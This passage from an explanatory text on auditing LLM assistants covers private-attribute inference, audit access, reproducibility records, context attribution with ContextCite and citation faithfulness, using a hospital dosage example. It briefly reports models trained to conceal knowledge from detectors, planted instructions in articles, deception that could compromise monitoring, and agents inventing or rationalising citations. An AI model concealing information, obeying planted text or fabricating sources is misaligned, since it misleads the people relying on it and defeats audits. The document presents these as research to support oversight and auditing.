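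After learning what each text revealed, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four texts, and 28% were not concerned about any, but the texts were not about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) gave 18 regular ChatGPT users a tool that lists conclusions a model could draw from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 of these inferences and were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 on a five-point scale, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

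Inferences made participants uncomfortable for different reasons. Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted a job advertisement into the chat, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that participant. Another 15 inferences were accurate but touched on something the participant did not want brought up, such as gender identity or unpublished research. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising.

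Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that take actions for the user. Eighteen people who are familiar with AI can't represent patients in general, but their answers suggest that a patient may accept a hospital's assistant inferring her pregnancy to warn her about a drug, and still object if the same inference reaches her employer.

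### Three separate audit checks

Whether an assistant infers private facts is too vague a question to test, so an auditor has to check separately whether the model can infer an attribute, whether its output reveals that attribute, and whether the attribute alters a decision.

| Check | Method | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: can the model infer the attribute? | Ask it about texts whose writers' true attributes the auditor knows | Whether it makes the inference when nobody asks |
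| Disclosure: does its output reveal the attribute? | Produce outputs with and without the sensitive material, and have a reader who sees only the output guess | Whether an actual recipient would notice or act on the clue |
| Influence: does the attribute alter the decision? | Run a counterfactual test that changes only the evidence for the attribute | Whether the change in the decision is justified |

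An assistant can pass the disclosure check and fail the influence check. For example, it might recommend the cheaper treatment to the patient who takes two buses but never mention money. Another assistant might do the reverse, mentioning her finances in a letter but giving every patient the same advice. Refusing to answer "What is this patient's income?" doesn't show that a model would pass either check, because it may still respond to the same clues in another question.

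Staab and colleagues tested what models can infer, and Huang and colleagues tested what models disclose. Neither experiment shows that an inferred attribute changed a decision. Such a change is sometimes appropriate, since pregnancy ought to affect some drug recommendations. If the advice changes when the auditor deletes the mention of the two buses, the model may have inferred low income or reacted to the travel time. To tell which, the auditor would need to vary other signs of income as well.

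### When most positive inferences are wrong

A model can score well on the capability check and still draw many false conclusions about people. Suppose a model infers from messages whether patients have a condition that affects 5% of them. If it detects 90% of those who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity), about 68% of the patients it flags will not have the condition.

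Among 1,000 patients, 50 have the condition, and the model identifies 45 of them. Of the 950 who don't have it, the model wrongly flags 95. It has then flagged 140 people, and the share of correct flags is:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.140} \approx 0.32$$

Only about 32% of the positive inferences are correct, although the model classifies 90% of all patients correctly. A program that always answered "no" would be correct for 95% of them but detect nobody with the condition. If half the patients had the condition, 90% of the same model's positive inferences would be correct. A hospital therefore can't apply an accuracy figure from a balanced test set to a rare condition. It needs the model's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence among its own patients.

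The 95 people with a false flag are worse off than the clinician who reads a wrong dose. The clinician can look up the right dose in a reference book, but only the people flagged could correct the mistake about them, and only if someone told them about it.

### Dashboards of inferred attributes

One response is to show people what the model has inferred. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presented TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel beside it that displayed the chatbot's internal model of the user. The panel initially marked every attribute as unknown. As the user typed, a probe, a small program that reads a property from a model's activations, estimated attributes such as age, gender and education. One version of the panel only displayed the estimates, while another let users change them to steer the chatbot. A user who corrects an attribute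 and sees the advice change has some evidence that the attribute influenced the advice.

In the user study, the accuracy of the probe's estimates rose steadily over the conversation for men but improved little for women, because the probe often misclassified women's gender and education. The researchers planned to repeat the measurement with a broader sample. Users can't tell whether an error on the panel comes from the chatbot or the probe. The panel can list only the attributes its designers chose.

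The Reflective Layer, a tool built by Monteiro and colleagues, analyzes a user's exported ChatGPT history. It extracts facts from the user's messages, draws conclusions from them, and gives each conclusion a confidence score and a sensitivity score. Users can trace every conclusion back to the messages behind it, which makes mistakes like the one with the job advertisement easy to find. But the conclusions come from a separate pipeline that has no access to ChatGPT's activations. They show what a model could infer, though ChatGPT may never have inferred or used any of it.

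The memory pages in commercial chatbots reveal even less. Users can read and delete what the system has stored, but Monteiro and colleagues distinguish stored facts from the conclusions a model draws from them. The model may also infer things about the user from the current conversation, even when the memory page is empty.

### Rewriting and anonymisation

Users can also try to remove the clues before a model reads them. Participants in the survey by Wang and colleagues rewrote each text to hide the attribute, and 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded on 24% of texts when it substituted placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer terms. These two figures count only the texts in which it detected something to change.

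Most participants paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. One changed a remark about "driving them around" to giving people "rides", and the model could still tell that the writer was a taxi driver. Deleting the clue, generalising it or making it ambiguous worked more often. The researchers chose a sample that balanced successful and failed rewrites, so the comparison indicates which strategies work better but not how often each would succeed in everyday use.

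Automatic anonymisers do better when they look for clues to an attribute instead of names and addresses. Yan and colleagues' method reduced the accuracy with which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred attributes from around 70% to between 24% and 42%, depending on the dataset and on which model did the rewriting. A second method adds a short string of text that makes the attacking model refuse to answer. Combined with rewriting, it reduced the accuracy of several small open models to below 5%. However, finding such a string requires access to a model's token probabilities, and an attacker who notices the string could delete it.

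Rewriting text hides some private attributes better than others. Shen and colleagues' rewriting method cut average inference accuracy on their version of PersonalReddit from 65% to 35% while keeping most of the text's meaning. Accuracy fell from 59% to 10% for location but only from 89% to 73% for gender, and it stayed at about 74% for income. The method keeps details that serve the writer's purpose. This limits any such defence in medicine, because a patient who asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy has to mention the pregnancy.

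For assistants with a memory, Huang and colleagues suggest withholding records that a task doesn't need, or having a second model edit the reply before it is sent. They also recommend asking the user first when fulfilling a request could reveal something private. They did not test these measures. Filtering could remove a medical fact that the task turns out to need.

### Explanations that disclose private facts

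An explanation of an inference has to name the attribute and the clues, so it can expose a person more clearly than the answer did. Yan and colleagues' anonymiser asks a model to explain step by step which parts of a text reveal the attribute, then passes the explanation to the model that rewrites the text. In one test, leaving out the explanation step raised an attacker's accuracy from 27% to 32%, so the explanations did help to locate revealing passages. The same explanations would be just as useful to someone who wanted to profile the writer.

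A hospital's AI assistant might advise against a drug and add that the patient's messages suggest an early pregnancy. The clinician needs that reason, but if the assistant copies it into an appointment letter, anyone who opens the letter learns it too. If the inference is wrong, the explanation spreads a false statement about her. Leaving the reason out of every document would prevent that, but it would also keep her from correcting a wrong inference.

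The hospital can instead match the explanation to the recipient. The patient could see the inference and the messages behind it in her own account, while the clinic's booking desk would receive only the time and length of the appointment. An auditor can often use totals to measure the error rate of such inferences, but tracing a single case requires the underlying messages. Keeping a list of inferred attributes for audits creates a new collection of sensitive data, and some entries may be inferences the assistant would never have made if nobody had asked it to explain. Monteiro and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the inferences inside the study's web application and collecting only those that participants chose to share.

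## Setting the audit question, the access and the records

Auditors have to break the question of whether the hospital's assistant is trustworthy into narrower questions. For each one, they need to decide what access they require and which records would let someone else repeat the work.

### Questions that evidence can answer

The table gives five questions from the hospital case. Contributive attribution means identifying the text that caused an output, which may not be the text the assistant cites.

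| Question | Suitable kind of explanation | Access needed | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which passage drove this recommendation? | Contributive attribution | The full context, and permission to edit it and rerun the assistant | The assistant cites the guideline, but only deleting the earlier doctor's note changes the advice |
| Does the patient's postcode change the recommendation? | Counterfactual test on many pairs of files | Outputs only | Referral rates differ between postcodes by more than a margin fixed beforehand |
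| Where did this false dosage come from? | Attribution to the context, then to the training data | The full context, and the training data if the error persists with an empty file | Nobody can find a source, so the hospital can't choose a repair |
| Do the assistant's stated reasons match what drove its advice? | The model's own explanation, checked by counterfactual tests | Outputs, and the full reasoning text if there is any | Changing a factor it named has no effect, but changing one it left out does |
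| Does the model estimate the patient's income and use the estimate? | A probe that reads activations | Activations, and permission to alter them | Altering the estimate changes the suggested treatment |

Auditors should choose the margin for the postcode test before they see any results, or they could later pick one that the assistant passes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends registering the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as many scientists do.

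### What each level of access makes possible

Auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs have black-box access. This is enough for the postcode test if they can submit edited files. To find the passage behind a recommendation, they also need the full context, which the vendor may withhold. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) places a system's instructions at the grey-box level, between black-box and white-box access.

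**Token probabilities.** Some providers return the probabilities of a few candidate tokens at each step. Auditors could then see, for example, that the probability of "not" after "Referral is" fell from 0.6 to 0.5 when the postcode changed. They would need hundreds of runs to detect that shift from outputs alone. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability also depends on that reasoning, which can vary between runs, so auditors would still need repeated runs.

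Some models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before the answer. If it mentions the earlier doctor's note, auditors know which passage to delete first. A provider can supply the full text, a summary or nothing, and a summary might omit the only sentence about the note. Hurel and colleagues list summaries and raw text separately and place the raw text at the grey-box level, so auditors can't assume that an ordinary customer account will include it. Auditors would have to test even the full text, because it is the model's own description of its reasoning.

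**Weights and activations.** White-box access lets auditors calculate how slight changes to each part of the input would affect the output, read activations with probes, and train the model further to look for abilities its developer tried to suppress. Anyone with suitable hardware can do all three with a model whose weights are public. Customers of closed models get far less access, although OpenAI let its customers train GPT-3.5 further through its online interface.

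Auditors with access to the training data could search it for pages that give the wrong dose. Published weights don't include this data, so a hospital with an open model may still be unable to trace a falsehood the model learned back to its source.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes training data and documentation as "outside-the-box" access, while Hurel and colleagues include them in white-box access. Because papers define these labels differently, an audit report should list what the auditors received instead of relying on the label.

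### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. Auditors may choose unrepresentative inputs, and a developer that learns the test questions can correct those answers without correcting the fault. Explanations based only on a model's inputs and outputs also often misidentify the causes of its behavior.

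The main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Auditors could compare answers to conservative and liberal users and find no difference, but one might still appear in the next conversation. If a classifier couldn't use the model's activations to tell the two groups apart, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics, though not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

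An experiment on concealment gives the argument some support. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) instructed models to hide what they knew about a topic, such as athletes, then trained classifiers to recognise a concealing model from short stories it wrote. For models with 70 billion parameters or more, the classifiers did no better than chance. This was a hard test of one kind of detector, since the stories had nothing to do with the hidden topic. The instruction to conceal was also in the prompt, so auditors with the full context could have read it.

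On the other side, mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), written by someone who does such audits commercially, describes the paper as typical of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside universities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more detailed case for treating black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access shows how the system behaves in practice, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors need deeper access.

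Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific. Outputs from the working assistant are better evidence for the postcode test than the model's weights, which contain neither the hospital's instructions nor its search tool. Auditors need more than outputs when the question is about a falsehood learned in training. Experiments are needed to measure how much white-box tools add in practice.

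### Why developers limit access, and what might change

Developers fear that outsiders could leak or steal a model, reconstruct it from what they see, or tamper with it. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, also list stolen passwords and access that continues after an audit ends as risks. Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a real risk but say developers have another motive to limit access, since a thorough audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability.

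Auditors could reduce the risk of leaks by working on the developer's premises, or by using an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used software from OpenMined and secure hardware to protect both sides' information. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

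The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Access can include a model's internal components, but Hurel and colleagues note that the meaning of "sufficient" remains unclear. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access to make the Code's wording more concrete. Black-box access might suit a minor update, and grey-box access might suit a release with much greater capabilities. The third level is white-box access with comprehensive information.

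Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit of a developer's safety and security claims can justify:

| Assurance level | Typical length | Main evidence | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks | Limited tests, with heavy reliance on the company's statements | Deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Direct evidence from a sample of systems and processes | Problems outside the sample, and undisclosed training runs |
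| AAL-3 | Years | White-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Few hospitals could pay that much to audit a supplier's model, so most would have to rely on audits arranged by the developer or a regulator.

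### Records that make an output reproducible

To investigate the 40 mg error, auditors have to recreate the conditions that produced it. For each output under review, the hospital and its vendor should keep:

- **Model version:** the provider, the exact version and the time of the request, because a product name can cover many versions.
- **Full context:** the instructions, conversation and patient file exactly as the model received them, including any cuts the software made to save space.
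- **Retrieved documents:** the passages themselves, in order, because a link may later lead to a revised guideline.
- **Sampling settings:** the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours probable tokens, and any length limit or random seed.
- **Tool calls:** every request the assistant sent to another program, such as a dose calculator, and what came back.
- **Repeated runs:** all the answers, including those that don't fit the auditors' conclusion.

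These records contain patient data, so they need the same protection as the file itself. Some laws also require logs.

Auditors learn almost nothing from a single rerun when outputs are sampled randomly. Suppose the assistant advises against referral in 60% of runs on one file and for it in 40%. Two runs on the unchanged file will give different advice 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Auditors who ran the file once with each postcode would often see the advice change even if the postcode had no effect.

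With n runs for each postcode, the standard error of the difference between the two referral rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If both rates are 0.4 and n is 100, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce differences of up to about 14 points (two standard errors). With 2,000 runs for each postcode, that range shrinks to about 3 points. Switching off random sampling for the audit would reduce the variation, but the results would then describe the assistant under settings the hospital doesn't use.

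Silent updates are a harder problem because more runs don't help. If the vendor changes the model in April, auditors investigating a March error may get 20 mg every time. They could wrongly conclude that the clinician misread the answer, or credit a repair that did nothing. Providers often offer a named, fixed version, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that third parties rarely check whether it stays the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider may also secretly substitute a different model, for example to save computing costs.

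A hospital can look for such changes by sending the same prompts at regular intervals. *You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples from different dates with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Tests that use token probabilities, where these are available, are more sensitive. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detected changes as small as one step of further training, even though the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. Neither method shows whether a change affects advice on referrals.

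If the provider claims to run a model with public weights, auditors can run their own copy and compare the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) used this approach to detect a compressed version of Google's Gemma model. A dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so the test questions should resemble those of ordinary users.

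The hospital can't recover the old model just by detecting an update, so it needs the provider to keep earlier versions available, or at least to give staff enough notice to finish open investigations. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the model version and configuration each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when these change materially. They acknowledge that there is not yet agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

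### Auditing the developer, the model and the application

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, responsibilities and records. A model audit tests the model's abilities and limits before anyone builds products on it, and an application audit examines a finished product and its effects over time.

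Each kind of audit could uncover something different about the false dosage. An application audit might find the old note in the patient's file. A model audit might reveal that the model often gets doses wrong for older patients, whatever product it runs in. A governance audit could show whether the developer knew about the problem and warned its customers. A model that passes a model audit can still give wrong doses in a hospital whose search tool retrieves outdated guidelines.

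The evidence is usually spread across several organisations. The hospital holds the patient files, the vendor controls the instructions and search tool, and a separate developer may hold the weights and training data. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that auditors may therefore need access to more than one company. If a hospital negotiates access only with its vendor, the vendor may be unable to provide the evidence needed to answer the dosage question.

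### The auditor's independence

Auditors decide which files to test, what margin to allow and how to describe the result, so a conflict of interest can affect the findings without anyone falsifying data. An auditor who hopes for more work from the vendor might test common conditions and leave out the rare, error-prone ones. Internal auditors can have better access, but Diakopoulos suggests calling a check by the product's own team an evaluation rather than an audit.

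Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because auditors may still fear losing future work or access. They recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Specialist AI auditors may struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few leading AI developers.

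AVERI, the institute behind these proposals, has ties to the industry. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy work at OpenAI, and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that employees of leading AI companies are among its donors. Readers need to know about these ties to judge the proposals, though the ties don't show that the proposals are biased.

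A hospital can protect its auditors' independence in its contract with the vendor. The contract can let the auditors choose the test files and publish unfavourable results after the vendor has had a chance to correct factual errors. It can also let them count an unjustified refusal of access against the vendor's claim, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

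## Tracing an output to the text the model was given

Suppose the assistant applies the guideline's 40 mg limit for younger adults to a 70-year-old, whose limit is 20 mg. A clinician who checks this answer against the passage finds nothing that supports it, so she may think the model made up the figure. But if the hospital deletes the sentence about younger adults and reruns the assistant, the answer changes, which suggests that the error came from that sentence.

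The deletion is contributive attribution, which identifies what caused an output. The clinician's check is corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports an output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced both terms but used "contributive" only for training data. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extended "contributive" to the text in the model's context. Text that supports an output may not have influenced it. If a model had already learned the 20 mg limit in training, it could have given the correct answer without using the guideline.

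### How ContextCite scores sentences

ContextCite, a method developed at MIT, removes parts of the context and measures how probable the model's original answer remains:

1. Split the context into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random subset of them. Each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. Compute the probability that the model would give its original answer, word for word, from the shortened context.
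4. Convert this probability p to a logit, ln(p/(1−p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1 but logits have no limits, so a simple sum can predict them better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times.
6. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the sentences present, and read its weights as the sentences' scores.

The formula is called a surrogate, because it stands in for the model:

$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \;\approx\; b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

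Here d is the number of sentences, v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and w_i is that sentence's score. The constant b is the predicted logit when every sentence is missing. ContextCite fits the formula with LASSO, a technique that sets most weights to zero and keeps those that improve the prediction.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Thirty-two runs with sentences removed were enough to fit an accurate surrogate, which identified two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer. An ordinary regression would need more runs than there are sentences, but LASSO needs fewer because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

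### A worked example

Take the answer of 40 mg and two sentences from the context, the rule for younger adults and the patient's age.

| Context | Logit | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Without the guideline sentence | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Without the age | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Without both | −1.2 | 0.23 |

A surrogate with b = −1.2 and weights of 3.0 for the guideline sentence and 0.2 for the age reproduces all four logits exactly, though LASSO would shrink the weights slightly. The guideline sentence drove the answer. A model that applied the guideline correctly would give 40 mg a lower probability when the text includes the patient's age of 70, so the age should have a clearly negative weight. Its weight is instead near zero, which suggests that the model hardly used the age.

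Cohen-Wang and colleagues test such scores by removing the k highest-scoring sentences together and measuring how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

$$\text{drop}_k = \ln p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full context}) - \ln p(\text{answer} \mid \text{context without the top } k)$$

For k = 1, the drop here is about 1.2, so the answer becomes less than a third as probable. A method that wrongly ranked the age first would produce a drop of only 0.03. The researchers ran this test with two small models on three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat the simpler methods they tried.

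### Sentences that hide each other

Leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time, fails when two sentences contain the same information. Suppose the earlier doctor's note also gives a limit of 40 mg. The logit is 2.0 with the full text, 1.9 without the guideline sentence, 1.9 without the note and −1.0 without both. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0.1, so an auditor would conclude that neither matters. If the hospital corrected only the guideline, it would still get the wrong dose because the note would still give the 40 mg limit.

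Random removal takes out both sentences in about a quarter of the runs. A linear formula fitted to the four cases gives each sentence a score of 1.5, so the auditor would find both. However, the formula now predicts individual cases badly. It gives a logit of 2.7 with both sentences present and 1.2 with one, but the true values are 2.0 and 1.9. The problem grows with the number of copies. If five sentences repeat the same limit, only one in 32 runs, on average, will remove all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest testing the formula on a few removals not used to fit it.

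Shapley values, the game-theory formula behind SHAP, handle overlap by averaging what each input adds over every possible order of adding the inputs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies them to retrieved documents. In the dosage example, the note adds 2.9 to the logit if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added after the guideline sentence, so its average is 1.5. An exact calculation needs a run for every possible subset, which means 64 runs for six documents and more than 10²⁹ for 98 sentences.

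| Method | What the score measures | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The fall in the answer's log-probability when one sentence is missing | Probability of a given answer | Misses redundant sentences, and needs a run for each sentence |
| Shapley values | A sentence's average effect over all orders of adding sentences | Probability of a given answer | Exact values are out of reach for long texts |
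| Gradients | How strongly the answer's probability reacts to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a sentence | Weights | Tiny changes may not predict the effect of deletion |
| Attention | The average attention weight on a sentence's tokens | Activations | Reliability varies between models |

In the ContextCite experiments, attention scores came close to ContextCite's results on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of removals, identified sentences that were less influential than those ContextCite identified, particularly when the sample was small. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer method that measures the distance between probability distributions and needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model.

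A Shapley value measures causal influence only to the extent that the quantity it divides does. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among web sources according to how well each supports the key points of an answer, as scored by a language model. That may be a sensible way to reward publishers, but it would give no credit to the sentence that the assistant misread.

### Limits and uses of removal

Deletion can change the meaning of the text that remains. If the file contains "The patient's father has diabetes. He takes insulin" and the software deletes only the first sentence, "He" may now seem to refer to the patient. Deletion can also miss an indirect influence. Suppose the assistant writes, "The limit is 40 mg. Her dose of 30 mg is therefore safe." ContextCite scores the second sentence while keeping the first fixed, so the guideline that states the limit may get no credit for the conclusion.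 The auditor would have to trace the first sentence separately.

Attribution with 32 removals takes about 32 times as much compute as producing the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and be reused for every sentence in the answer. A hospital could do this more easily for disputed answers than for all of them.

ContextCite looks promising for finding planted text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in articles and found that ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first in more than 95% of successful attacks, although some of the test sets had only about 20 examples. In one case, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York. ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text, and the model still refused when the planted text was absent.

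Contributive and corroborative attribution also work well together. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when given only the highest-scoring sentences than when given the whole context. A clinician could likewise find the sentence an answer was based on, then check whether that sentence applies to her patient.

### Working without token probabilities

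ContextCite requires the probability of an answer the auditor supplies, which many commercial services don't provide. If a provider returns probabilities only for tokens the model has produced, an auditor can compare the probability of "40" between contexts only if the words before it in the answer are the same.

If the provider returns only text, the auditor can estimate the probability by running the assistant 20 times on each shortened context, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the share that give 40 mg. With 32 shortened contexts this takes 640 runs, and a share near one half still has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so only strong influences will stand out. To save runs, she can remove whole documents first and then test single sentences within an influential document. She also has to adjust shares of 0 and 1, which have no finite logit, for instance by adding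 half a run to each count.

Running ContextCite on an open model instead of the vendor's model would be cheaper, but the scores would explain the open model's answer. The vendor's model may have relied on a different sentence.

### Training a model to cite

Many assistants write citations along with their answers. These are claims by the model about its sources, and developers can train it to make better ones. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal to score citations without human labels. For each statement r in an answer, the model proposes several sets of sentences to cite. If C is the context and E the cited sentences, the score of a set is:

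$$\text{reward} = \ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the cited sentences are sufficient to produce the statement. The second is low if they are necessary, because the statement becomes improbable without them. If the statement's probability is 0.80 given only the cited sentence and 0.27 given everything except that sentence, the reward is about 1.1. For an irrelevant sentence, the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.88, and the reward would be about −1.5.

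Chuang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the citations with the highest reward, then used the reward to choose among ten candidates for each statement. The model's F1 score, which combines how fully the citations support the answer with how many of them are relevant, rose from 73.8 to 79.1. ContextCite, which they tested with a related model, scored 64.3 with 32 removals and 68.9 with 256.

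However, this benchmark uses GPT-4o to judge whether the cited text supports each statement, so it measures corroboration. ContextCite would lose points for correctly identifying a sentence that the model misread. The results show that a causal training signal can produce citations that better support the statements, but not that SelfCite's citations are more faithful or that ContextCite is worse at finding causes.

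### Do cited sources exist?

A search assistant looks up web pages before it answers, while a research agent runs many searches and writes a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten such systems, most of them from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. Between 3% and 13% of the links also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. These were probably invented, though some of the pages may have existed because the archive is incomplete.

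Overall, the two research agents invented links more often than the search assistants did, but the rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. In a separate test on expert-written questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine failed to open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave those three models a tool that checks links, the share of broken links fell below 1%. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, had the same tool but kept producing links that had failed the check.

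### Do they support the claim?

A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports a claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. Among the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The share of supported claims fell with more searching, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the maximum number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

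The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model did the grading, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments, and it counted unclear cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, which may have assigned some sources to claims they were not meant to support. The gap between relevant pages and supported claims is probably too large for these choices to explain fully.

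The measured share of unsupported citations can depend on which model judges them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked citations by biomedical research agents and found that 15.9% of the working citations did not support the claim according to one judge model, and 10.6% according to another. The main judge read only titles and abstracts, so it could have missed support in the full papers.

Auditors also have to decide which text to check a citation against, because many systems shorten documents before the answering model reads them. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) measured citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement. For one summarising method, precision was 0.86 against the summaries but 0.12 against the original text. Mody did not check the automatic grading against human judgments. If a hospital's search tool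 summarises guidelines, the assistant could cite the summary accurately and still misstate the guideline.

Research agents can add further stages. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, the stage that writes the report draws on a plan, notes from other stages and a list of web addresses. An error in a note can reach the report even if the writing stage copies the note correctly, so the auditor needs to keep the text passed between stages as well as the final report.

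### Did the model use them?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement and causally affected it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model can fail the causal condition: it answers from memory, then adds a citation that merely fits the answer. Such a citation may still be correct, in which case a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong.

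To test whether a model was choosing citations by matching words, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from an answer into another document and ran the model again. If the citation moved to that document, they took it as a sign of word matching. In Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents, the citation moved in up to 57% of cases.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with an open 7-billion-parameter model and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the context.

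In the main test, the citation followed the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control rate was zero, so the earlier experiment's lack of a control does not explain its much higher figure. The two experiments used different models, planted words and ways of counting. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

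Khan and Bhuyan call these citations unfaithful, but the planted words can count as weak support for the answer. The test shows more directly how easily matching words lead the model to cite a passage. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, since the model may have answered from memory in both runs. But the test needs only outputs and permission to edit the context, so a hospital could run it on a closed model.

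To test more directly whether the assistant uses the cited guideline passage, the hospital can delete it and run the assistant several times. If the advice stays the same, either another passage contains the same information or the model learned it in training. Removing the other relevant passages too helps to show which. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that there is still no reliable way to verify that retrieved text, rather than memory, governs an answer. If the assistant still gives 40 mg after the hospital has removed every mention of the drug's dosage from the context, the hospital has to look for the source in the training data.

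## Tracing an output to training data

If the assistant still answers 40 mg when nothing in its context mentions the drug's dosage, an investigator with access to the training data can use a text search to find documents that contain this wording. Determining which documents caused the model to give this answer is much harder, and for large models researchers can only estimate it.

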